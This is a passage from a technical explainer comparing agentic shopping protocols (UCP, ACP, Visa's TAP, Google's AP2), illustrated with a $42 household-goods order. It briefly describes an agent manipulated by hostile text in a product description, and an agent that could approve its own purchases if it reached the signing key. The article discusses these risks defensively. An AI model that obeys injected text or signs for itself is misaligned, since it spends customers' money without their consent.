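        { "transport": "mcp",
          "endpoint": "https://cornergoods.example/ucp/mcp" }
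      ]
    },
    "capabilities": {
      "dev.ucp.shopping.cart":     [ { "version": "2026-08-25" } ],
      "dev.ucp.shopping.checkout": [ { "version": "2026-08-25" } ],
      "dev.ucp.shopping.fulfillment": [
        { "extends": "dev.ucp.shopping.checkout",
          "version": "2026-08-25" } ]
    },
    "payment_handlers": { "com.google.pay": [ { "id": "gpay" } ] }
  }
}
```

The `services` part specifies where the agent should send requests. Each capability is a function the shop supports, and an extension adds to a capability. For example, the fulfilment extension adds delivery or collection to checkout. A payment handler is a set of instructions for paying in a particular way, such as with Google Pay. A full profile can also contain public keys that others use to check the shop's digital signatures.

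The names are reversed web domains, so `dev.ucp` belongs to whoever owns ucp.dev. Any company can add functions under its own domain without permission. UCP requires an agent to check that a function's schema comes from the matching domain before using the function. This stops an impostor from publishing its own version of another company's function, but it does not show that the domain's owner is honest.

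The agent's maker also publishes a profile, and the agent includes the profile's address in every request. UCP's *Core Concepts* explains that the shop can use the keys in the profile to check the agent's signature, so the agent doesn't have to register with the shop first. A shop that wants more assurance can still issue credentials to agents it knows.

### Agreeing on what both sides support

The shop compares the two profiles and decides which functions to use:

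1. It keeps the capabilities that appear in both profiles.
2. For each one, it picks the newest version that both sides list. If they have no version in common, it drops the capability.
3. It drops any extension that no longer has a capability to extend, and repeats this step until nothing changes.

If the agent's profile lists checkout and fulfilment but not carts, the agent and the shop agree to use only those two, and the agent puts the detergent straight into a checkout. Versions must match exactly. An agent that lists only the April version of checkout cannot use the August version, so a shop that wants to serve older agents must publish a separate profile for them.

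If negotiation fails because the agent and the shop have nothing in common, the shop can reply with a link to its website. The customer can still finish the purchase there, though less conveniently.

### From catalogue to refund

The catalogue functions let an agent search a shop's products or look one up by its identifier. The cart holds goods while the customer is still deciding. Once the customer wants to buy, the agent can pass the cart's identifier to the checkout instead of listing the goods again. Google announced the catalogue functions and the cart in March 2026, in *AI shopping gets simpler with Universal Commerce Protocol updates*.

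**The checkout** has a status, which tells the agent what to do next. UCP's *Checkout Capability* defines six:

| Status | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| `incomplete` | Something is missing or wrong | The agent corrects it |
| `requires_escalation` | The shop needs the customer | The customer continues on the shop's website |
| `ready_for_complete` | The shop has everything it needs | The customer reviews and places the order |
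| `complete_in_progress` | The shop is processing the order | The agent checks back, or deals with any further request from the shop |
| `completed` | The shop has accepted the order | The agent can follow the delivery |
| `canceled` | The checkout has expired or is no longer valid | The agent starts again if necessary |

An agent can correct a badly formatted phone number itself, but it has to bring in the customer if, for example, the shop's tools cannot book a delivery slot or the shop reviews all orders above $500. A checkout expires after six hours unless the shop sets another deadline.

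Two rules are easy to get wrong. An update replaces the whole checkout, so an agent that changes the delivery address must also resend the list of goods. If the connection drops while the agent is placing the order, it must first check with the shop whether the order went through. If that is still unclear, the agent may resend the identical request with the same identifying key, which lets the shop recognise a duplicate so the customer does not get two deliveries.

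**Identity linking** connects the agent to the customer's account through OAuth. UCP's *Identity Linking Capability* makes this optional. A customer can buy detergent as a guest, but needs a linked account to use saved addresses, loyalty benefits or past orders. Google requires two permissions when a shop links accounts with Google's services, one to read orders and one to manage checkouts. These permissions are narrower than write access in PAP's draft 0.1, but neither includes a spending limit.

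**The order** function handles what happens after the sale. According to UCP's *Order Capability*, the record contains the goods, the delivery promises, a log of what actually happened, and a second log for refunds, returns and disputes. If a bottle leaks and the shop refunds $14, the refund becomes a new entry in the second log, and the original order stays visible.

### The same functions over MCP

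UCP defines what the messages mean and leaves the shop to choose how they travel. A shop can use ordinary web requests, MCP, Google's A2A, or a checkout page embedded in the agent's app. Over MCP, each operation becomes a tool. To start the example order, the agent would send something like this:

```
{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_checkout",
    "arguments": {
      "checkout": { "line_items": [
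        { "item": { "id": "D-204" }, "quantity": 1 },
        { "item": { "id": "T-110" }, "quantity": 1 }
      ] },
      "meta": { "ucp-agent": {
        "profile": "https://agent.example/profile.json" } } } } }
```

The first item is the detergent at $14, and the second is a box of dishwasher tablets at $21. The agent wraps them in the same `tools/call` request that MCP would use to fetch a weather report. UCP defines the tool's name, the format of its inputs and the field for the address of the agent's profile. If the shop used ordinary web requests instead of MCP, the agent would send the same list of items to a checkout URL and put its profile's address in a header.

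UCP fills the gap that MCP leaves for shops. The household-goods shop and the pharmacy both offer `create_checkout` and return a total in the same place. The agent's software must still fetch the schemas for whichever extensions the shop uses and combine them.

Shopify runs UCP over MCP on real shops. It provides separate cart and checkout tools, and an agent can turn a cart into a checkout by passing on the cart's identifier. If the checkout requires the customer to step in, the agent sends them to the shop's own site to finish.

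### The $42 order through UCP

After the agent adds the customer's address and chooses standard delivery, the shop replies with the full price, in cents:

```
{ "id": "chk_42",
  "status": "ready_for_complete",
  "currency": "USD",
  "totals": [
    { "type": "subtotal",    "amount": 3500 },
    { "type": "fulfillment", "amount": 400 },
    { "type": "tax",         "amount": 300 },
    { "type": "total",       "amount": 4200 }
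  ],
  "continue_url": "https://cornergoods.example/checkout/chk_42" }
```

The agent can now compare $42 with the $50 limit. The status suggests that it could place the order, but under UCP's normal rules it may not do so alone. It must hand over to what the specification calls a trusted, deterministic screen, which displays the checkout's actual contents and does not depend on what an AI model writes. The customer reviews and places the order there. The exception is a checkout that supports AP2 mandates, which let the customer approve in advance.

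Payment takes three steps. First, the shop lists the payment methods it accepts for this order. The agent's app then obtains a token or encrypted payment details from the customer's wallet provider, such as Google Pay. Finally, the app sends the token or details to the shop, which charges the customer through its usual payment company. The shop marks the checkout as completed and must send the customer a confirmation email, so the customer has a record that did not come from the agent.

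### The $42 order through ACP

With ACP, a shop usually starts by sending an AI company a feed of its products, prices and stock. The feed makes search fast but can be out of date by the time somebody buys. UCP agents can query a shop's catalogue directly, but Google also relies on merchants' feeds to show products in its AI services, so the difference is smaller in practice.

According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) website, each AI company runs its own sign-up process, and each merchant decides which agents to accept. Supporting ACP therefore does not automatically put a shop's products in an AI service.

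According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Documentation*, the agent opens a checkout session once the customer has chosen the goods, and can then read, update, complete or cancel it. The session starts out not ready for payment and becomes ready when the shop has the details it needs. It ends as completed or cancelled. The exchange for the example order is much like UCP's. The agent sends two product identifiers and an address, and the shop returns delivery options and a total of 4200 cents.

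The main difference comes at payment. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes how this works in ChatGPT:

1. The customer saves a card in ChatGPT and confirms the $42 order.
2. OpenAI sends the payment details directly to the shop's payment company, with limits on their use.
3. The payment company returns a token that is valid only within those limits.
4. OpenAI passes the token to the shop in the request that completes the session.
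5. The shop charges the token through its payment company.

The limits, which ACP calls an allowance, might look like this:

```
{ "allowance": {
    "max_amount": 4200,
    "currency": "usd",
    "merchant_id": "corner_goods",
    "checkout_session_id": "cs_42",
    "expires_at": "2026-10-20T18:00:00Z" } }
```

A thief could not spend this token at another shop, use it twice or charge more than $42. The payment company enforces these limits, according to Eco. The shop can treat the token like any other payment method, so it doesn't need a separate payment system for agents.

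Only payment companies and merchants with the strictest level of card-security certification can connect directly to OpenAI for these tokens. Other shops need a payment company that has built the connection. Stripe was the first, with its Shared Payment Token. Adyen and Checkout.com have since documented their own versions, so a shop that adopts ACP is not tied to Stripe, even though Stripe helped write the protocol.

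ACP can also run over MCP, according to sysdesign-wiki, so a shop that chooses MCP could still use either checkout protocol.

### When delivery raises the total to $53

Suppose the shop runs out of standard delivery slots while the agent is working on the order, leaving only a $15 express option. The goods and tax still cost $38, so the total rises from $42 to $53.

Under both protocols, the shop recalculates the total and sends it back. The basic checkout doesn't give the shop a binding spending limit, so the shop has no duty to stop at $50. UCP has a field in which an agent can describe what the customer wants, and the specification gives the example of a gift under $50, but the shop may use this field only to make better suggestions. The agent has to notice that 5300 cents is more than 5000, then look for cheaper goods, try another shop or ask the customer.

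If the agent fails to notice, UCP relies mainly on the customer, who sees $53 on the trusted screen and can refuse. If the delivery price changes after the customer has pressed the button, the shop can return the checkout to `incomplete` instead of placing the order, and the agent then has to try again to complete it. The payment token may also block a $53 charge, depending on the payment handler, since UCP does not require every handler to issue tokens with a maximum amount.

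**ACP** has an extra safeguard, but it depends on timing. If OpenAI has already obtained a token limited to $42, the payment company should refuse a charge of $53, and OpenAI needs a new token. But if the price rises before OpenAI requests a token, the token system doesn't prevent it from requesting one for $53. The limit protects the customer's budget only if the AI company bases it on that budget.

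If the token's limit were $50 instead of $42, a small rise in the delivery charge would not interrupt the purchase. But the shop could also charge up to $8 more than the customer last saw, unless the agent or the shop asked the customer again. When the customer is present, limiting the token to the exact total is safer.

### Who holds the card and who keeps the customer

| | UCP | ACP |
|---|---|---|
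| Who holds the card details | Usually a wallet provider, such as Google Wallet or Apple Pay | In Instant Checkout, the customer saved the card in ChatGPT |
| What the shop receives | A token or encrypted payment details, as the payment handler requires | A single-use token limited by amount, merchant and time |
| Merchant of record | The shop | The shop |
| Who handles delivery and returns | The shop | The shop |

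Neither protocol requires the AI model to have access to a card number, but the company that runs the agent may handle one. Eco writes that under ACP the agent never receives the number, but Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* reference tells AI companies to supply the card details when they request a token. Their servers are therefore part of the payment system and need protection, even if the model has no access to the card details.

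UCP also lets the shop keep the customer's card on file. A customer who has linked an account could see a card already saved with the shop, and the agent would receive only a label and a reference that the shop recognizes. This is convenient for regular orders, but it puts no new limit on the card.

The merchant of record is the same in both cases, but it is less clear who has the customer relationship. Google tells merchants that they keep their customer data and relationships under UCP. The merchant learns who bought what and can email the customer afterwards, but it doesn't necessarily see the conversation in which the customer described the problem, compared three detergents and rejected two.

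The AI company sees that commercially valuable conversation under either protocol, and can also influence which shop the customer considers. Linking accounts restores some of the shop's usual role by letting it apply a loyalty discount or recognise a regular buyer, but only after the agent has chosen that shop.

### Instant Checkout and Walmart's result

The main public test of ACP was Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT. It launched in September 2025 with US Etsy sellers, and more than a million Shopify merchants were due to follow (Fortune, 2025). According to Times of AI, the customer pressed the buy button, and OpenAI took a fee on each completed sale.

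Few shops joined Instant Checkout. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that on 3 March 2026 Shopify's president said around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, including other companies' tools as well as ChatGPT. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* reports that OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March.

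OpenAI explained the decision in a 24 March blog post, quoted in part by The Keyword. It said the first version had not been flexible enough, and that merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI focused on helping people find products.

The best-known evidence of how shoppers responded comes from Walmart. Search Engine Land's *Walmart* reports that the company had offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout since November 2025. According to PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped. Here's what comes next*, Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of product and design, told WIRED that the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, was three times lower for purchases inside ChatGPT than when people clicked through to Walmart's website. WIRED published the figure on 18 March.

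The figure compares two groups of shoppers who started in ChatGPT: those who clicked through to Walmart's website and those shopping in the chat. It does not compare ChatGPT users with everyone who visits the website, although headlines are easy to misread that way. In a made-up example, if 3 in 100 people who clicked through bought something, the rate in the chat would be about 1 in 100.

Several things other than the place of checkout could have contributed to the gap:

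- **The shoppers chose their own route.** Somebody who bothers to click through to a shop may already be more likely to buy. Walmart would have had to assign shoppers to the two routes at random to rule this out.
- **The products may have differed.** PPC Land describes a comparison between products on sale inside ChatGPT and products that required a visit to Walmart's website. If the second group contained more everyday goods, for instance, it could have sold better anywhere.
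- **Instant Checkout handled one item at a time.** Briefly's summary of the PPC Land article mentions shoppers' fear that their goods would arrive in several packages. The detergent and dishwasher tablets in the example would have needed two orders, perhaps with two delivery charges.

The published result is also only a ratio, so it does not show how many people bought by either route or how much of the difference could be due to chance. Walmart had a reason to favour its own checkout, because it was about to bring Sparky, its AI shopping assistant, into ChatGPT. In Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026), Danker promoted Sparky as a way to give customers the usual Walmart experience wherever they start.

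Even so, a threefold gap is large, and Walmart acted on it. The result is good evidence that the first version of Instant Checkout lost sales for a big retailer with a familiar website. It is much weaker evidence about ACP, because the protocol's messages could have worked perfectly while shoppers disliked a checkout without a cart. The test also doesn't show how an agent with a $50 budget and permission to buy would perform, since a person made every purchase.

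OpenAI still uses ACP for product discovery in ChatGPT, according to Claw Times, but customers pay elsewhere. Retail Insight Network reports that customers of Shopify merchants now find a product in ChatGPT and then pay in the merchant's own shop, which opens in a browser inside the app or in a separate tab. Retailers can also build apps for ChatGPT. These apps can take payments, but Forrester found that most merchants with such apps send customers to their own sites instead.

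This brings ChatGPT closer to UCP's arrangement, in which a shop can take over the checkout whenever it needs to. Shops get their carts, loyalty schemes and familiar pages back. Customers have to take an extra step, but Walmart's result suggests that many did not mind it, at least in early 2026.

### Who runs the protocols and what changed from May 2026

Google and Shopify are permanent members of UCP's Governing Council, and Stripe joined them on 28 April 2026. UCP's *Announcements* (2026) also records that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe gained seats that month on the council that oversees the technical work. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* names Stripe, OpenAI and Meta as the creators of ACP. Stripe and Meta therefore have a say in both protocols, so they have little reason to want either one to fail.

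From May onwards, UCP set up separate groups for particular industries and functions:

- **Food**, on 16 July, with members including DoorDash and Uber Eats
- **Lodging**, on 11 August, with members including Booking.com, Expedia, Hilton and Marriott
- **Payments**, on 2 September, with members including Adyen, PayPal, Coinbase and Stripe.

The main technical change came in UCP's 25 August release, its first since April. It prepared the protocol for groceries, many of which shops price by weight. An agent can now order 1.5 pounds of bananas at 79 cents a pound, and the shop rounds the price once, to $1.19. If the agent asks for pounds and the shop sells by the kilogram, the shop must either reject the request or convert the quantity and show a warning.

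The release also lets agents find physical shops and their opening hours. For payments, it added support for deposits, instalments, orders split between several payment methods, and 3D Secure, the check in which a bank asks a customer to confirm an online card payment. Handa's slides list loyalty benefits at checkout and easier account linking among the other additions.

Some changes broke existing software. Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes* reports new formats for delivery options, customer consent and the keys in a profile. A shop that uses any of these has to update its software before it moves to the new version. Comparing profiles makes these changes less disruptive, because a shop can support the April and August versions at the same time.

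Agents cannot necessarily use everything in a new specification right away. Shopify added the August version to its shops' profiles without changing which functions they support. Search Engine Journal notes that the release did not make grocery orders or hotel bookings available in any AI service. A first draft of the hotel-booking function followed on 25 September.

ACP has fewer recorded changes over the same period. xpay's *ACP* gives 17 April 2026 as the date of the protocol's stable version, which includes carts, discounts, delivery options and delegated payments. A cart would have removed one likely cause of Walmart's poor result, but OpenAI had withdrawn Instant Checkout by that date.

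## How an agent proves that it may pay: Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Google's Agent Payments Protocol and card tokens

Under both UCP and ACP, the shop receives a payment token at the end of checkout. Before shipping the detergent, the shop has to decide whether it is dealing with a known agent, whether the customer authorised this purchase, and whether the bank will honour the payment.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) identifies the agent, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what the customer authorised. The card token, its limits and the bank determine whether the payment goes through. A shop needs to check the agent, the authorisation and the payment, because a reputable agent can place an order that nobody asked for, and a customer can authorise an order on a card that can't cover it.

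### How a shop recognises an agent

A website can try to identify the sender of an ordinary web request by its IP address and a line of text naming the software. Lohe and Allen point out in *Securing agentic commerce*, a post for Cloudflare, that a sender can fake both.

TAP relies on a digital signature instead. The agent's developer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and registers the public one with Visa, which lists it in a directory. The agent signs its requests with the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. A request to look at the detergent might be as follows, with the long strings cut short:

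```
GET /products/D-204 HTTP/1.1
Host: cornergoods.example
Signature-Input: sig2=("@authority" "@path");
  created=1792515600; expires=1792519200;
  keyid="poqkLGiy..."; alg="Ed25519";
  nonce="k3Vx9Qe7..."; tag="agent-browser-auth"
Signature: sig2=:jdq0SqOw...:
```

The signature covers the shop's domain (`@authority`), the page (`@path`) and the other values in `Signature-Input`. The `keyid` identifies the public key, the `nonce` is a string the agent uses only once, and the `tag` shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. This request is valid for one hour, like the one in Lohe and Allen's example.

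According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the shop's main task is to rebuild the signed text from the request it received and test the signature against it. A shop can leave this to a company that already filters its traffic. Cloudflare runs seven checks:

1. It confirms that the request contains both signature fields.
2. It fetches the public key from the directory, unless it already has a copy.
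3. It confirms that the current time falls between `created` and `expires`.
4. It looks for the nonce among those it has seen recently.
5. It confirms that the tag is one of the two that the protocol allows.
6. It rebuilds the text that the agent should have signed.
7. It verifies the signature with the public key.

If a thief copies the request and sends it to the same page again, Cloudflare recognises the nonce and rejects it. After an hour the request has expired, and the thief cannot extend it because the agent signed the expiry time. Sending it to the pharmacy also fails, because the rebuilt text then contains the pharmacy's domain and no longer matches the signature. The copy could still get through if it arrived before the original, but normal web encryption makes that difficult.

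With these checks, a shop can admit some agents without admitting every automated visitor. In the tests by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, many sites turned away agents that merely stated who they were. A shop has little reason to admit an agent based on a name that anyone can copy. Cloudflare planned a ready-made rule that lets agents registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's other bot filters. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* quotes Visa's description of TAP as "no-code functionality", but adds that merchants may need to connect to Visa's developer platform to use the verification system.

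A registered key is evidence of who runs the agent, but it doesn't show how well the agent shops. In Cloudflare's example, the signature covers the address of a page but nothing about a cart, so it would be valid whether the agent then ordered one bottle or 12. TAP also defines signatures for recognising the customer and for payment, and an agent that Visa has approved can carry payment data in the form the shop prefers for its checkout.

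The directories belong to the card networks. TAP's first specifications apply only to Visa's network, and Mastercard keeps a separate directory for its own scheme, Agent Pay. Both schemes build on Web Bot Auth, a proposal for signing automated web requests, and American Express plans to use it too. The checks are similar as a result, but a developer who wants both networks to recognise their agent has to register with each. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the two networks and Ant International, a payments company, are trying to make their protocols work together.

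In June 2026, Visa announced a system for scoring agents and an "Agentic Registry" (Visa, 2026). In November, it released a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

### Visa cards in ChatGPT

Visa's largest step into agent shopping so far was its link with ChatGPT, announced on 10 June 2026. In Visa's example, described in ABC News' *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (2026), an Associated Press report, a customer asks for wireless headphones under $150, and ChatGPT finds a pair and buys it with the customer's linked Visa card. ChatGPT could potentially buy from any merchant that accepts Visa, whereas Visa's earlier attempts worked only with a single retailer or a small group of merchants.

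Dina writes that the connection uses TAP. The Associated Press report does not mention the protocol and describes Visa's part as payment authorisation and fraud monitoring. Either way, merchants no longer have to join individually, which was an obstacle for Instant Checkout. OpenAI had also charged those merchants 4% of each sale, or $1.68 on the $42 order, which many thought was too much. Visa and OpenAI have not published the new arrangement's fees.

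The customer's limits become part of the payment system. PYMNTS's *Visa and OpenAI Unlock Agentic Commerce* lists spending limits, merchant categories and required approvals among the possible controls, along with tokens that replace card numbers. A limit on the card credential still works when the agent misreads the customer's instructions, unlike the $50 limit under PAP's draft 0.1.

The Associated Press reports that banks and retailers worry that customers may overspend through agents, that agents may buy the wrong item, and that customers may deny having authorised a payment. A spending limit addresses the first problem, but the other two require a record of what the customer agreed to buy.

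### AP2's two mandates

AP2 keeps that record in mandates. An early description of AP2 lists three types, for the customer's intent, the cart and the payment. Version 0.2 has two, the checkout mandate and the payment mandate, and each can be open or closed. An open mandate contains the customer's conditions for a future purchase, while a closed mandate applies to one purchase.

| Mandate | When open | When closed | Who checks it |
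|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Which shops and goods the customer accepts | One exact checkout | The shop |
| Payment | Limits on the amount, shop, card and dates | One exact payment | The wallet provider, the card network if involved, and the shop's payment company |

The open checkout mandate does roughly what the old intent mandate did, and the closed one replaces the cart mandate. "Wallet provider" here means the company that supplies the means of payment, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls the credential provider.

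If the customer is present, they see the finished $42 checkout and approve two closed mandates. If they want the agent to buy while they are out, they approve two open mandates in advance. The agent later signs closed mandates with its own key, and the companies that verify these check them against the customer's conditions.

In both cases the customer gives approval on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software without an AI model. The screen could belong to the agent's app, a wallet or a bank. The agent drafts the mandates but cannot sign them on the customer's behalf.

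For the household goods, the open mandates might contain these conditions:

```
Checkout mandate:
{ "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
      "allowed": [ { "id": "corner_goods",
                     "name": "Corner Household Goods" } ] },
    { "type": "checkout.line_items", "items": [
      { "id": "line_1", "quantity": 1, "acceptable_items": [
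        { "id": "D-204", "title": "Laundry detergent, 2 litres" } ] },
      { "id": "line_2", "quantity": 1, "acceptable_items": [
        { "id": "T-110", "title": "Dishwasher tablets" } ] } ] } ] }

Payment mandate:
{ "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD", "max": 5000 } ] }
```

Real mandates also contain the agent's public key, and the payment mandate includes a reference to the checkout mandate. An expiry time is optional, though AP2 recommends a short one.

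Under the rule for goods, the checkout must contain every item on the list in the right quantity, and nothing else. An order for 12 bottles of detergent, which write access under PAP's draft 0.1 might have allowed, would break this rule. The customer can list several acceptable products for one line, so the agent could buy another brand if the usual one has sold out.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is less consistent about the unit of the spending limit. The definition requires a whole number of cents, but the short example beside it sets a maximum of 100.50. A longer example follows the definition, using 20000 for $200. A developer who copied the short example and wrote 50.00 for the $50 limit could set a limit of 50 cents. Worse, software that read 5000 as dollars instead of cents would allow a $5,000 order.

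If a mandate contains a type of condition that a company's software cannot interpret, the check must fail. The company can then ask the customer for direct approval.

### Who vouches for the customer's approval

A signature on a mandate is useful only if the shop and the wallet provider trust whoever holds the signing key. AP2 allows two arrangements.

In the first, the customer has a digital credential from an issuer outside the agent, and the trusted screen uses it to sign. AP2's example is a payment credential in an EMVCo format. The customer can use one credential with many agents, and a shop does not need a separate relationship with each agent's maker.

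Alternatively, the agent's maker can sign. This is simpler to set up, but every shop and wallet provider has to decide which makers to trust. The maker must also keep the signing key where the AI model cannot reach it, because a model with the key could approve its own purchases. If a customer complains about the agent, the main evidence that the customer consented comes from the agent's maker, a conflict of interest that an outside credential avoids.

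Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is designed to prove what the customer approved. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for sign-in standards, says AP2 defines consent and Verifiable Intent provides the evidence for it. Verifiable Intent ties the customer to a cryptographic key, often protected by their device, and records the limits on what the agent may do. Different companies can check the same approval while seeing only the parts they need, so a shop might see the goods and the bank the amount.

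Google and Mastercard have given both specifications to the FIDO Alliance for further development. According to the Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group. This means Visa, which owns TAP, now has a say in how AP2 develops. Members from Google, OpenAI and CVS Health chair a parallel group on how agents prove their identity, and one of its vice-chairs is from Amazon.

### Limits on the payment token

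A token can restrict a payment whether or not the shop uses AP2. Stripe's ACP token, for example, specifies one merchant, an amount and an expiry time. Visa's controls for ChatGPT can restrict the category of merchant instead of specifying one merchant.

If the customer has already chosen the household-goods shop, a token limited to that shop gives a thief the fewest chances to use it. If the agent is supposed to compare shops, a category limit lets it choose among them, but a stolen token might then work at any shop in the category. Issuing the token only after the agent has chosen a shop lets the agent compare shops and still limits the token to one.

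In AP2, the wallet provider releases a token only after checking a closed payment mandate, which specifies the shop and the exact amount. The open mandate can set wider limits, such as a list of shops, a range of dates or the cards that the agent may use.

AP2 also supports a budget for repeat purchases. With the $100 monthly allowance from the earlier example, the company that checks the payment mandate must reject a third $42 order in the same month. To do this, it has to keep a running total, which a token for a single purchase does not require.

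A valid token does not guarantee payment. The card's issuer can decline the charge or ask the customer to confirm it through 3D Secure. AP2 requires such a request to appear on a trusted screen. Even an agent with valid mandates then has to wait for the customer to respond.

### The $42 order while the customer is out

With all these mechanisms in place, the order could go as follows:

1. The customer reads the conditions on the trusted screen and approves them with a fingerprint. The screen's software signs the two open mandates.
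2. The agent visits the shop with a TAP request tagged for browsing, and the shop lets it in.
3. The agent fills a cart through UCP. The shop returns a $42 checkout that carries its own digital signature.
4. The agent prepares closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its key.
5. The wallet provider confirms that $42 is within the $50 limit and releases a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, in a request tagged for paying. The shop compares the goods with the customer's list.
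7. The shop's payment company confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and charges the card. The agent receives signed receipts for the checkout and the payment.

A hash, a short code calculated from the shop's signed record, ties the mandates to the right checkout. If anyone changes the price or the goods, the record produces a different hash and the mandates no longer match. The shop's signature also gives the customer evidence of what the shop promised, beyond the agent's own log.

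When the customer is present, a normal visit to the shop's checkout page can often replace the closed mandates, according to AP2's specification. The mandates are worth the added complexity mainly when nobody is there to check the total.

### An impostor, a $53 total and the wrong bottle

Each mechanism catches different mistakes. The table is for a customer who has approved the open mandates above and a token with a $50 maximum.

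| Problem | TAP | AP2 | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impostor poses as the customer's agent | Catches it | Catches it | Does not identify the agent |
| Delivery raises the total to $53 | Does not check | Catches it | Catches it |
| The agent buys the wrong item for $42 | Does not check | Catches it if the mandate lists the goods | Does not check |

An impostor can copy the name of a well-known agent, but it cannot produce a signature that matches the agent's registered key, so a shop that uses the Trusted Agent Protocol can turn it away before it sees a cart. At a shop that does not use the protocol, the impostor may reach the checkout, where it has no mandate to present. Stealing an open mandate would not be enough, because the mandate contains the real agent's public key and only that agent can sign the closed version.

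These protections fail if the impostor steals the agent's private key. They also do not stop a real agent that somebody has manipulated, for example through hostile text in a product description, because that agent has a genuine key and passes TAP's checks. AP2 assumes that nobody can currently prevent such manipulation reliably, and treats every AI model as a potential attacker.

AP2 is therefore designed to limit the damage. A manipulated agent with the mandates above could not spend more than $50 on an order, use another shop or add a games console to the cart. With a looser mandate, such as one that allowed anything the shop sells for under $50, it could buy an overpriced or useless product, and the purchase would still pass every check.

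The protection against repeated orders is weaker. AP2 forbids an agent from using the same open mandate for a second purchase unless it has received a signed rejection of the first. This rule applies to the agent's own software, and the specification requires that this part not depend on the AI model. Wallet providers, card networks and payment companies may, but need not, reject overlapping mandates. If the agent's safeguards failed and nobody else checked, two $42 orders could both go through under a $50 limit.

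The $53 total fails when the agent asks the wallet provider for a token, because it exceeds the limit in the payment mandate. The customer approved that limit before leaving, so the agent cannot raise it. This prevents a problem in ACP, where an AI company that had not yet requested a token could request one for $53. The agent can look for a cheaper option or ask the customer to come back and approve the new total.

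If the price rises to, say, $46 after the wallet provider has released a token for $42, the new checkout has a different hash, and the shop's payment company should refuse to process the old token for it. The closed mandate covers one exact amount, so the customer is protected even though both prices are under $50.

The shop checks only the goods and the merchant, so it does not need to know the $50 limit. This helps the customer slightly, because a shop that knew the limit would have a reason to offer the agent a basket just under it, at $49.

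A wrong item is the hardest error to catch. If the agent puts a $14 bottle of fabric softener in the cart instead of the detergent, the total is still $42, the agent is still registered, and the token is still valid. The shop has a reason to refuse only because the checkout mandate lists the goods.

A list that strict leaves the agent little to choose. Product identifiers often belong to a particular shop, so a customer who wanted the agent to compare five shops might have to approve five sets of identifiers. The customer can leave the list out and let the agent choose, but then the shop can't check the softener against the customer's instructions. An unsure shop can ask the customer to confirm, which AP2 suggests when a request does not name a specific product.

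### Why a valid signature is not enough

The mandate prevents a mistaken purchase of softener only if it identifies the right product. The agent writes the mandate based on its understanding of the customer's request, so if it confuses the two products at that stage, it will put the softener's identifier in the mandate. A customer who glances at "2 litres, lavender" and presses the button has then signed for softener, and every later check will succeed.

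AP2 tries to prevent this by having the agent repeat back what it expects to buy before the customer leaves. That helps if the customer reads the summary and the product's title is clear. It helps less if the title leaves out a detail that matters. For example, a customer with an allergy may need a detergent without perfume, and the agent may have missed the warning on the product page. The signature is evidence that the customer approved a particular bottle, but not that they would have chosen it after reading a full description.

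The documentation somewhat oversells the protocol by presenting signed mandates as the answer to an agent that "hallucinates" and makes an incorrect purchase. Mandates are a good safeguard when the agent departs from what the customer signed, but they do not correct an error that was already in the mandate. Such errors are unlikely to be rare, given how often the small models in the shopping test described earlier filled the cart wrongly, though stronger models should do better.

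The shop's signature has a similar limit. It shows that the shop offered this product at this price and that nobody altered the offer on its way to the customer, but not that the shop described the product accurately.

### What happens in a dispute

If the customer complains to the bank, the mandates and receipts can show what each party approved. An investigator recalculates the hash of the shop's checkout, confirms that both mandates refer to it, and repeats the checks that the shop and the payment company should have made. The outcome depends on where the softener entered the order:

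- If the mandate listed detergent, the shop should have rejected the softener, and the evidence counts against the shop.
- If the mandate listed softener, the shop did what the signed record told it to do. The customer's complaint is then mainly about the agent.
- If someone other than the customer approved the mandate, the question is how that person got past the trusted screen, which concerns whoever issued or controlled the signing key.

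AP2 has no rule for who bears the loss in any of these cases. Its stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks set such rules, and it leaves the dispute procedure to the networks.

The bank or card network may have the payment mandate, which contains the amount and the shop, but only the agent and the shop are expected to hold the checkout mandate, which lists the goods. In a dispute about the goods, such as the fabric softener, the bank has to get the checkout mandate from one of the two companies that might be at fault. AP2 version 0.2 has no automatic way to request it, although the specification notes that one would be very useful. The hash prevents either company from supplying a different checkout without detection.

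EMVCo is working on the same gap from the card networks' side. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely share what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo's draft framework would give them a way to obtain this information. Until something like it is in use, a bank that sees a $42 charge from a household-goods shop has no standard way to check whether the customer asked the agent to buy detergent.

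## How Shopify lets browser agents complete a checkout

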